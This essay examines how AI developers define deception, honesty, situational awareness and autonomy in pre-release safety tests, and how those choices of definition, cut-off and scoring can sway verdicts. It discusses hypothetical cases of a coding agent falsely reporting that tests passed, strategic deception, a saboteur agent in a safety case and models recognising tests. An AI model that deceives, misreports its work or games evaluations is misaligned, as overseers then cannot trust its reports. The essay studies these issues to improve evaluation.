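# How AI Developers Choose Definitions of Deception, Honesty, Situational Awareness and Autonomy in Safety Tests

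## The properties being tested and who defines them

Companies that build large AI models test their knowledge and skill before release. They also test whether a model deceives people, whether it is honest, whether it recognises that it is being tested, and how far it can work without supervision. These properties have no agreed definitions, so whoever runs the test has to define each one by something they can count, and that choice can determine whether the model passes.

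In February 2026, OpenAI needed to know whether its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had "long-range autonomy", roughly the ability to carry out a long chain of actions with no person directing it. The company acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no robust test for this. It relied on indirect measures such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and reported that it did not yet have evidence that the model had this ability.

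### From a word to a number

Honesty, deception, situational awareness and autonomy are constructs, meaning properties that nobody can observe directly and that testers must infer from behaviour. An operationalization is the concrete task, scoring rule and cut-off that stand in for the construct in a test. To measure engineering skill, for instance, OpenAI gives a model a copy of the company's code from before a past change, describes the change, lets the model edit the files and then runs hidden tests. An attempt succeeds if all the tests pass, and the model's score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Construct validity is the degree to which a score like this measures the intended property.

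The scoring rule is easy to overlook, but it can change a result substantially. On simulated network attacks, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 tries at each scenario and recorded a pass if any try worked. On a benchmark of web vulnerabilities, it scored single attempts to measure how consistent the model was. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten passes a 16-try scenario with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but scores 10% on single attempts. Neither rule is wrong, but the 16-try rule is the cautious one for a dangerous capability because it makes the model look more dangerous. The same rule would greatly overstate a model's honesty, since one honest answer in 16 would be enough to pass.

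A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer promises to act when a model's capability or behaviour reaches certain levels, called thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.

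A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving test results and safety judgements. One common judgement is the rule-out, a finding that the model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI ruled out High self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex based on the code-change test and a set of 20 questions about past bottlenecks in its own research, each of which had held up a major project for at least a day. In the card, OpenAI describes the threshold in terms of how good the model is, as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". The framework instead defines it by how much more a whole staff gets done, which neither test measures.

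Tests like these are proxy evaluations, which measure something related to the property because no direct test exists. In its framework, OpenAI describes its automated tests as measures of proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score that staff choose in advance. The final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which nobody can write down in advance in the same way.

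In *Safety by Measurement*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish capability, what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, from propensity, what it tends to do by default. They also point out that a test can show that a model has a capability but can never prove that it lacks one. Autonomy is mostly a question of capability, and honesty is mostly a question of propensity. Deception involves both, so "the model is not deceptive" might mean that it can't deceive or that it usually doesn't.

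### Deception and honesty

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false. Most people would add "on purpose", but an AI system's intent can be hard to determine. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The user now believes something false, but the agent may either have intended that or merely produced the sentence that usually ends such reports.

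Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define strategic deception as inducing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". Testers who use this definition therefore need some account of what the model was pursuing. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition meant to work without access to mental states. Under it, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T accepts the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not operate as though it were true. This definition does not refer to belief, but it still requires intent. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, looks for what it calls covert action. OpenAI describes this as behaviour in which a system strategically misrepresents,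 omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important.

These definitions give different results in ordinary cases. If the user in the example distrusts the report and reruns the tests, nobody has accepted the falsehood, so no deception took place under the S-and-T definition. Apollo could still record a covert action if the misreport was strategic. If the agent had made no false statement but had kept quiet about skipping the tests, a scorer who checks statements for falsehood would find nothing, whereas Apollo's wording covers omissions.

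Honesty is ambiguous in a different way. It usually means saying what one believes, but people also use the word loosely for making statements that turn out to be true. The difference seldom matters much with humans, but it often matters with models. For example, a model whose training data ended before an election may sincerely name the previous president when asked who holds the office, if a model can be sincere. A test that compares answers with the facts would mark this one false, while a test that compares them with what the model holds to be true would treat it as an honest mistake.

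Scoring a model's honesty against its beliefs requires some way of finding out what it believes, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes attributions of belief to AI systems as contested. Scoring against the facts avoids that problem, but a model that knows more makes fewer false statements, so it can look more honest than its predecessor while being just as willing to assert what it believes is false. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the broader concern that safety scores may mainly reflect a model's underlying capabilities.

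### Situational awareness and autonomy

Situational awareness, for a person, means knowing where you are and what is going on around you. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, applied the term to a model that understands it is a machine-learning model, has a sense of how its developer trains it and what its evaluators want, and can use this knowledge to score better. Cotra called the concept "fuzzy" and expected people to split it into finer measurements once they tried to test it.

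This description of situational awareness does not separate knowing something from acting on it. A model can state that it is a language model because its training data or instructions contain that sentence. Working out from small clues that the current task is a test is a different ability, and behaving differently as a result is a third. Uuk and colleagues divide situational awareness into self-knowledge, inferences about one's situation, and actions consistent with both.

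*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides situational awareness differently. It contains a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, about a coding agent that might sabotage its employer's code. In this safety case, a model has situational awareness only if it knows facts about language models and their deployment, can relate those facts to objectives, and actively seeks information about its own deployment and oversight. The safety case includes an explicit assumption that these components completely define situational awareness for its purposes. Under this definition, a model that knows and infers a lot but never seeks information would lack situational awareness. The safety case also holds that a saboteur needs both situational awareness and expert-level stealth, so showing that a model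 lacks either is enough to argue that it is safe. Each component added to the definition therefore makes it easier to conclude that a model is safe. The safety case does include the objection that a misaligned AI without situational awareness could still do harm.

Of the four properties, autonomy has the widest gap between its ordinary and technical meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the common understanding of autonomy in people as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act accordingly. Almost no safety tests look for this in a model. Testers usually mean that the model can finish long tasks, work without human help, or do a researcher's job. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that works for ten hours but asks for approval every twenty minutes is good at long tasks but not very independent.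 An agent that needs no help with ten-minute chores may still be unable to do a researcher's job. In 2025, OpenAI split its single "Model Autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to survive and replicate, because it considered these distinct and said they had different evaluations and threat models.

### Who decides

The developer usually writes the definition, builds or picks the test, sets the cut-off and reports the result. At OpenAI, staff develop or adopt the evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat models, reviews the results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.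 An outside evaluator can bring its own definition, as Apollo did for GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI wrote the summary of Apollo's findings in the system card.

The law has done little to change who defines these properties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Johnston was accusing OpenAI of breaking its own rules, and the company replied that it was confident in its compliance.

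OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the California act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, shows how much a risk rating can depend on the choice of words. It grades the risk of losing control of a model in three tiers. A model in the lowest tier shows "basic situational awareness when elicited" and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. In the highest tier, the awareness is "nuanced". The table gives examples but no score at which basic awareness becomes nuanced, and OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was also revising its older Preparedness Framework.

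### Three claims and how each could fail

The suspicion that developers choose definitions that let their models pass safety tests combines three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The mildest claim is that each property has several definitions that a reasonable expert could defend. The examples above make this plausible, and researchers in the field say much the same. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says that a clear understanding of situational awareness is lacking and calls for better definitions of its different types. The claim would be false if independent research groups kept arriving at the same definition, or if every alternative to a leading definition misclassified obvious cases.

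Different definitions can still produce the same verdicts about a model. The direct way to check is to score one model, ideally one set of its answers, under several definitions. If the verdicts agree, the vagueness is harmless. Uuk and colleagues did something similar when they graded the quality of 19 studies of eight properties. They concluded that situational awareness in the models of the time was "weakly implausible". Stricter grading changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous grading could change it to "weakly plausible". However, they varied how strictly they graded the studies, not how they defined situational awareness. They also found this property the most sensitive of the eight to measurement, so its changing verdict is weak evidence about the other seven.

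The serious accusation is that developers end up with whichever defensible definition lets their model pass or avoids the need for a safeguard. This depends on the other two claims, because a developer can only favour a definition if rival definitions give different results. It could happen in two ways. Someone at the company may know how the model fares under each definition and choose accordingly. Or the bias may arise without anyone choosing it, because staff re-examine and sometimes repair a test that raises an alarm but not one with a comfortable result, and clarify ambiguous wording when the strict reading would cause problems for the company. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but together they favour the developer. Grey and Segerie warn that organisational incentives might lead laboratories to present gains in capability as gains in safety, which could happen in either way. Such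 incentives are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that developers have done this.

A single convenient definition proves little. Suppose a model would pass under two of five defensible definitions. A developer who chose without considering the result would still pick a passing definition 40% of the time. The probability of doing so in at least nine of ten such choices would be about 1 in 600, so chance would be a poor explanation for that pattern. The pattern still wouldn't show whether the developer chose convenient definitions deliberately or drifted toward them unintentionally. Showing deliberate choice would require dates and internal records that establish that someone knew the results before settling the definition. Pre-registration would count against deliberate choice in any particular case. It means recording definitions, measures and cut-offs before seeing results, with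 a date that outsiders can check. Drift would be doubtful if a developer's choices went against its own interest about as often as an outsider's choices would.

Some of these choices make it harder for a developer to clear its own model. When GPT-5.3-Codex refused to answer questions in biology tests, OpenAI counted the refusals as successes in its threshold decisions, so that the model's caution would not hide its ability. In cybersecurity, the model solved 12 of the 15 attack scenarios in OpenAI's own suite and none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test by the outside firm Irregular. OpenAI could have used the second result to argue for a lower rating, but it treated the model as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI went further and rated its Astra model Critical, the first it had placed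 at that level, which required stronger safeguards.

These cases are evidence against any blanket version of the accusation, but they are weaker evidence about honesty or autonomy. A developer can benefit from announcing that its model is very good at hacking, but not in any obvious way from announcing that it lies. Cybersecurity also had three benchmarks with cut-offs, which left less to interpretation, whereas OpenAI had no robust test or cut-off for long-range autonomy.

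## Why an undefined property leaves room for choice

Psychologists had to test undefined properties long before AI developers did. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to work out what a test's makers should check before publishing it. Some tests were easy to check. An employer who tests applicants by having them manipulate blocks can later compare their scores with how well they do the job. A test of anxiety can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell for sure how anxious a person is.

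Cronbach and Meehl (1955), two members of the committee, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* how researchers could still validate such a test. They imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. If further evidence shows that X also correlates with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

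Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. The construct gets its meaning from this network, so if people know few of the laws, the meaning is loose. Two people can then draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If A takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and B includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it doesn't.

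Researchers have specified less about how honesty in AI models relates to other properties and test results than psychologists had for anxiety in 1955. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe explicit networks of such relationships as missing from the field. Without one, a tester whose model does well on one honesty test can't say which other tests the model should pass, and a bad result on another test doesn't clearly count against the first result.

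### Where a choice can hide

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into computing, where they thought people tended to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing. One of their examples, COMPAS, is software that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". But police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders, so the score partly reflects how police behave. A judge who reads "high risk" will probably think of crimes rather than arrests.

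Jacobs and Wallach also note that people who agree on what a construct means can still have a technical dispute about how to measure it. Disputes about the meaning itself are about values, even when they seem to be about formulas. The dispute over whether an AI agent deceives its user by keeping quiet is mostly about meaning, so better statistics won't settle it.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is the range of things people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition from that range, with an account of which observable things count towards it. The instrument is what is used to count them, including the annotation guidelines and scoring rules. The last level is the measurements themselves.

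A developer might want to measure deception in a coding agent. In its broad sense, deception includes lying, bluffing, misleading by omission and perhaps flattery. The developer defines it as reporting a step that the agent's logs show it never took, which excludes omissions. It then writes 200 coding tasks, decides whether "the tests should pass" counts as a report that they did pass, and picks another model to grade the results. The agent misreports its work in 14 tasks, so the measured rate is 7%. A reader of the system card may see only the word "deception" and that number.

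The tester made choices at every step, but the move from the background concept to a definition is the easiest to overlook. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often seem to skip it and go straight to the instrument. The definition is then only implicit in the grader's instructions and the selection of tasks, which few people outside the field will examine. For example, researchers who measure how much training data a model repeats must decide how long a match has to be, such as 30 or 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and whether a translation counts. These decisions look like software settings, but they determine what "repeating" means. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition or had none.

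Even a tester with a clear definition can build the test in many ways. Many tests of AI agents use a second model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on retail tasks in which swapping one simulated customer for another changed the agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. Caban also argues that faults at successive stages multiply. If a test loses 30% of the valid signal in task generation, 20% in simulation and 25% in grading, it retains 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb and the percentages are only illustrative, but they show how tolerable losses at each stage can add up to a poor test.

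### Matching the claim to the evidence

Whether a test is good enough depends on what its user wants to conclude from it. Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a construct or about a criterion, which the tester can measure directly. They then ask how far the claim goes beyond the measurement, and require stronger evidence the further it goes. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably solve textbook linear algebra exercises too. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model has an expert's mathematical reasoning.

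The coding agent's 7% misreporting rate could likewise support several claims. "The agent misreported its work in 14 of these 200 tasks" requires little more than accurate logs and careful grading. "It will misreport about 7% of customers' tasks" also requires the test tasks to resemble what customers ask for. "The model is mostly honest" requires evidence that misreporting goes together with other kinds of dishonesty, such as hiding mistakes. A developer that tests only the first claim lacks the evidence to announce the third. Salaudeen and colleagues would have the developer narrow the claim rather than discard the test, which seems right, although "mostly honest" is the claim that customers and regulators care about.

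Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on the same work, warns that companies may overstate what their models can do, intentionally or not. Companies are tempted to understate dangerous abilities and undesirable behaviour, however. When a model doesn't show some behaviour in a test, the developer concludes that the behaviour is absent or rare, but a small test is weak evidence for that. If an agent does nothing deceptive in 20 independent scenarios, its true rate of deception could still be as high as 14%, because an agent with that rate would show no deception in all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

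### Flexibility without dishonesty

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much ordinary choices in research can distort a result. Psychologists conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive, which means finding an effect where there is none. Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 sets of random data with no effect in them and analysed each set in several ways, as a researcher hoping for a result might. If the researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the false-positive rate rose to 9.5%. It reached 60.7% if the researcher could also collect extra data after a disappointing first look, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental groups.

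They also used this kind of freedom in a real experiment with 20 students. By conventional statistical standards, the experiment showed that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to ambiguity combined with the desire for a result, and they assumed that most researchers try to be honest. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that the cutoffs for discarding reaction times as "too fast" included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these is clearly wrong, so a researcher can choose the one that helps produce the desired result and sincerely believe the reasons for it.

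Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that even a single analysis can have the same problem if its details depended on the data. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, gives the example of a researcher who notices a striking pattern among men but not women and then tests only that. The researcher can truthfully say "I only did one comparison", but different data would have prompted a different comparison.

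Safety tests can become biased in a developer's favour in the same way. Suppose a model fails an honesty test, and an evaluator reads the transcripts, removes several confusing questions and finds that the model now passes. If the model had passed the first time, the evaluator might never have read the transcripts, and any confusing questions that helped it would have stayed in.

The comparison with psychology is limited because the simulated data contained no effect, so every positive result was a mistake. There may be no fact about which definition of honesty is correct. If so, a developer that picks a convenient one hasn't necessarily reached a false verdict, but outsiders learn less about the model when it passes.

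### What the freedom to choose is worth

A developer can be more likely to report a pass if it chooses a definition after seeing the results. Suppose a property has five defensible definitions and a model has a 30% chance of passing under each, independently of the others. A developer that commits to one definition in advance has a 30% chance of a pass. One that sees all five results and chooses which to report can report a pass unless the model fails all five, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With only two results to choose from, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the definitions always agree, the chance stays at 30%.

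Most real definitions of a property fall between full agreement and independence. If all five agree half the time and are independent the other half, the developer's chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.83, or about 57%. Definitions can also conflict, which can make the choice even more useful to the developer than independence does. For example, a model that refuses most questions would do well on an honesty test that counts false statements and badly on one that counts omissions.

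Suppose an honest model passes under each definition with probability 0.9 and a dishonest one with probability 0.3. If the developer fixed the definition in advance, an honest model would be three times as likely to pass as a dishonest one, so a pass should triple a reader's odds that the model is honest. If the developer instead reported the best of five independent results, an honest model would almost always pass, but a dishonest one would pass 83% of the time. A reported pass should then raise the reader's odds by a factor of only 1.2. The developer could restore most of the lost information by publishing all five results, without anyone having to agree on a definition first.

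### Other routes to a favourable verdict

A developer can also change the verdict without redefining the property, for example by adding a condition to the trigger for a safeguard. Suppose a safety framework requires tighter security once a model can do a month of engineering work unaided, and staff think there is an 80% chance that their model can. The company then revises the rule so that it applies only if the model can also do the work more cheaply than a person. If a model that can do the work has a 40% chance of meeting the new condition, the chance that the rule applies to the same model falls from 80% to 32% (0.8 × 0.4).

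The new condition might be sensible, for instance if only cheap labour would be dangerous. But an extra condition joined by "and" can only make a trigger less likely to be met, never more likely, as happened with the three-part definition of situational awareness in the coding-agent safety case. Adding a condition for passing a test makes the test harder, so a reader has to check whether the new condition applies to meeting the trigger or to passing the test.

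Moving the cut-off is simpler. An agent that misreports 7% of its tasks fails if the cut-off is 5% and passes if it is 10%. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can support an invalid claim if the cut-off doesn't suit the consequences of a wrong decision. For most of these properties, nobody can show which cut-off is right, so it is hard to dispute a developer's decision to move it.

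A third way to change the reported rate is to choose a different denominator. Suppose a model lies in 12 of 1,000 test conversations, a rate of 1.2%. Only 60 of those conversations gave the model something to gain by lying, and all 12 lies occurred in those 60, so its rate in them is 20%. Both figures are correct. The lower one is useful for estimating how often the model will lie to an ordinary user, and the higher one for deciding whether to trust the model when its goals conflict with the user's.

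The developer can also choose where the burden of proof falls when the evidence is inconclusive. One rule requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger, while another requires them only if someone shows that the danger is real. Suppose tests clear three of ten models, show that two are dangerous and leave five unresolved. The first rule puts safeguards on seven models and the second on two. A vaguer property leaves more models unresolved, so the choice of rule affects more of them. OpenAI came close to using both rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first for hacking and the second for long-range autonomy.

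Cronbach and Meehl argued that nobody should base "terminal decisions" on a test until its proponents had shown that its scores behaved as the theory predicted. By that standard, a developer shouldn't release a model because it passed an unvalidated honesty test. However, the developer could cite the same standard to dismiss an unvalidated test that indicated a danger. The standard doesn't cover what to do without a trustworthy test. That depends on which mistake would be worse, and for a serious danger it favours requiring safeguards until the developer can rule the danger out.

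### Choosing a measure and training for one

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, as when a developer changes a model to score well on a fixed measure. Choosing a favourable definition is easy to confuse with this, but in that case the developer changes the measure and leaves the model alone.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a version of this in schools. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test still measures something real, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, a model that has practised on questions much like those in an honesty test could pass it without becoming more honest elsewhere. Branford and Kraft report suspicions that developers tailor their training to SWE-Bench, a popular coding benchmark. They also quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said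 that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In this third variant, the developer keeps the measure and picks the model to fit it.

Picking a convenient definition and training towards a test also need different remedies. If a developer commits to a definition before testing, it can't choose among results afterwards, but it has a fixed target to train towards. Keeping the test questions secret makes training towards them harder, but doesn't stop the developer from picking a convenient definition.

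### Pressures in the other direction

Developers also have reasons to avoid the most convenient definition, including a commercial one. Branford and Kraft describe how laboratories at the top of the benchmark rankings gain prestige, citations and trust, so a company wants its models to look capable. Autonomy is a selling point, and a company that defines it narrowly in a safety report may be advertising the same model as able to work alone for hours. Anyone can compare the report with the advertising. This commercial pressure does not discourage a convenient definition of honesty, because looking honest helps a company with both its customers and its safety reviewers.

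Reputation matters most when outsiders can check a developer's claims. If a developer clears its model under an unusual definition, a researcher can test the released model under an ordinary one and publish the result. This is much harder if the developer keeps the model for internal use.

Legal liability could encourage either careful or vague definitions. A company that calls its model honest may have to defend the word in court, which is a reason to define it carefully. But a precise definition makes it easier for a regulator or plaintiff to prove that the company broke its promise, so its lawyers may prefer a vague one.

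Finally, people sometimes change a definition because they have learned something. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. People then found that mercury expanded as things felt hotter, that observers agreed well when they read its level on a scale, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The thermometer became the standard, even though the only evidence for it at first was its rough agreement with touch. Similarly, a developer that learns its deception test counts a fictional villain's lines as lies should change the test.

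Cronbach and Meehl said that a researcher who rescores or reinterprets a test in this way after seeing the results must validate the new version on fresh data, because otherwise the theory may be "gerrymandered" to fit the first sample. A developer could do this by running its revised deception test on new prompts, and on older models as well as the one that failed. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if the revision does little except pass the model that failed, but if it also detects lies that the old version missed, the developer has probably improved the test.

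## What systematic reviews found about definitions

Several teams have reviewed large numbers of AI tests to see how often the makers define what they measure and justify their conclusions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these reviews and the one Branford and Kraft cite. It covers 445 benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then discarded papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445.

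For each benchmark, one expert answered questions about how its makers had defined the property, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims. The team coded 46 papers twice to check consistency. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

### Missing and contested definitions

About 78% of the papers defined the property they tested. The reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 22% of the papers gave no definition, 37% gave a contested one, and 41% gave one that most experts would accept. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8% of the sample, often had contested definitions. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example.

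Benchmark makers are at fault if they don't define what they measure, but they can't always avoid a contested definition. Any definition of honesty, for example, will be contested, however carefully it is worded. Benchmark makers can still justify the definition they choose, but many don't. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as using tasks from real programming work. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar properties. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether a different definition would have produced a different result.

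Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission matters when a model's score is close to a cut-off. A model that answers 86 of 100 questions honestly passes a cut-off of 85, but the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so it could easily fail on another 100 questions of the same kind.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. It asks the makers of a benchmark to:

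- define the property, say what the definition leaves out and measure any components separately;
- keep other skills, such as following a required format, from affecting the score;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of relevant tasks;
- explain the limits of any data they reuse;
- check whether models have already seen the questions in training;
- report uncertainty and use statistical tests;
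- analyse the errors that models make;
- justify the benchmark as a measure of the property, and compare it with existing ones.

They recommend publishing the completed checklist with the benchmark and explaining any skipped items. A developer could complete the checklist and still use a favourable definition, because it requires a precise definition but not a particular one. But the items on exclusions and comparisons would make such a choice easier to notice. Measuring components separately would also help with a property like situational awareness, because a high score for having knowledge would be visible even if the score for acting on it was low.

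*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks, including ones on bias and privacy. Its reviewers searched preprints and AI ethics conferences as well as the main technical conferences. They coded benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160 benchmarks, and then coded 50 more to make sure. A second reviewer checked each benchmark's coding. Of the 210 benchmarks, 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 34% specified which risks they did not cover.

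The two reviews agree that definitions often lack support, but they drew on many of the same conferences, so they are not fully independent.

### The kinds of deception that benchmarks cover

Even a benchmark with a clear definition may cover only part of what people mean by the term it defines. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked which ways of misleading people were tested by 50 benchmarks related to deception. All 50 tested fabrication, or producing false content. Nine tested omission, or leaving out relevant information. Three touched on statements that are true but misleading, but none of the three focused mainly on them.

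A developer who wanted to count a coding agent's silence about skipping its tests as deception would have few existing benchmarks to choose from, while one who counted only false statements would have dozens. A developer could therefore end up with the narrower definition by picking a popular benchmark, without having compared definitions.

Much of the imbalance is probably because false statements are easier to test, since a grader can check them against the facts. Shi and colleagues point out that testing for omission requires someone to specify what the model should have said, and testing for misleading statements requires someone to judge what a listener would infer. They also warn that a model trying to deceive people might prefer true but misleading statements, because these are the hardest to detect and penalise.

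Shi and colleagues define deception as producing outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs, whether or not the model intends to do so. In their example, a model wrongly tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports using a supplement to treat anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may be agreeing with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have a goal that the user's false belief would serve. All three could count as deception under their definition, but only the last would count under a definition that requires a strategy. The answer is the same in each case, so a test based only on the answer can't distinguish them. Of the 50 benchmarks, 58% dealt with deception that doesn't require a goal.

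### What a pass rate leaves out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. A pass rate counts every failure equally, so a model that lies about having read a long document in 5% of tasks gets the same score as one that lies about having deleted a customer's database in 5% of tasks.

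Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks graded how severe a failure was, and only 14 of those justified their grades by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 relied on the makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. A developer who wants to account for severity would therefore often have to invent a scale, and that choice could also affect the verdict.

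A pass rate also depends on the mix of questions. The reviewers illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. On one benchmark, it refused 81% of requests for sexual content and 85% of requests involving violence or extremism, so it looked about equally safe in both areas. But in a large collection of real conversations, sexual requests made up 5.9% of queries and violent or extremist ones 0.8%. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model failed to refuse suggests that unrefused sexual requests would make up about 1.15% of all queries and unrefused violent or extremist ones 0.12%, a nearly tenfold difference. These estimates are rough, since one collection of conversations may not represent all users. They also ignore severity, and violent content might do more harm per answer.

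### Three verdicts on situational awareness

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of an AI system. The properties included situational awareness, strategic deception and agency (which covers autonomy), but honesty was not among them. Some studies dealt with more than one property, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to grade.

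Three members of the team graded each combination for construct validity, content validity (whether the test covers all important aspects of the property) and external validity (whether the finding would hold outside the experiment). They could choose "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided each grade.

The team then used a fixed rule to turn the grades into a verdict on each study. If any grade is "insufficient", the study's evidence is "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" grades make the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the evidence. With fewer, the property is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues stress that they are not probabilities. A verdict of "weakly implausible" therefore does not mean that a model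 probably lacks situational awareness.

No study made any property "highly plausible". The only study with a "highly" verdict was a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, which found evidence against situational awareness. No study received a "reasonable" grade for external validity, and researchers may never be able to fix this for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test could itself be dangerous.

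Five other studies examined situational awareness. Two found it weakly plausible, two found it weakly implausible and one was speculative. Under the rule for combining studies, a property is rated highly implausible only if at least one study reaches that verdict and no study provides even weak evidence for the property. The two weakly positive studies therefore limited the overall verdict to "weakly implausible".

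A stricter grader could mark a study "insufficient" if it hadn't tested whether the model was only repeating patterns or answers it had memorised. If this made both positive studies speculative, they would no longer block the stronger verdict, and situational awareness would be rated "highly implausible". Grading the evidence for a dangerous property more strictly can therefore make the property look more firmly absent.

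If the studies were graded more generously, the sixth could be included again, leaving three on each side. Uuk and colleagues judged that situational awareness could then become "weakly plausible". But their rules, read literally, seem to classify such evenly divided evidence as "speculative". The shift to "weakly plausible" therefore depends partly on their judgement, unlike the shift to "highly implausible", which follows from the rules.

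The stricter verdict also depends on the paper by Phuong and colleagues keeping both of its "reasonable" grades, each of which it received by two votes to one. Applying the rule to each rater's own grades shows how close this was:

| | Construct validity | Content validity | External validity | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
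| Rater 2 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Rater 3 | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Majority | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

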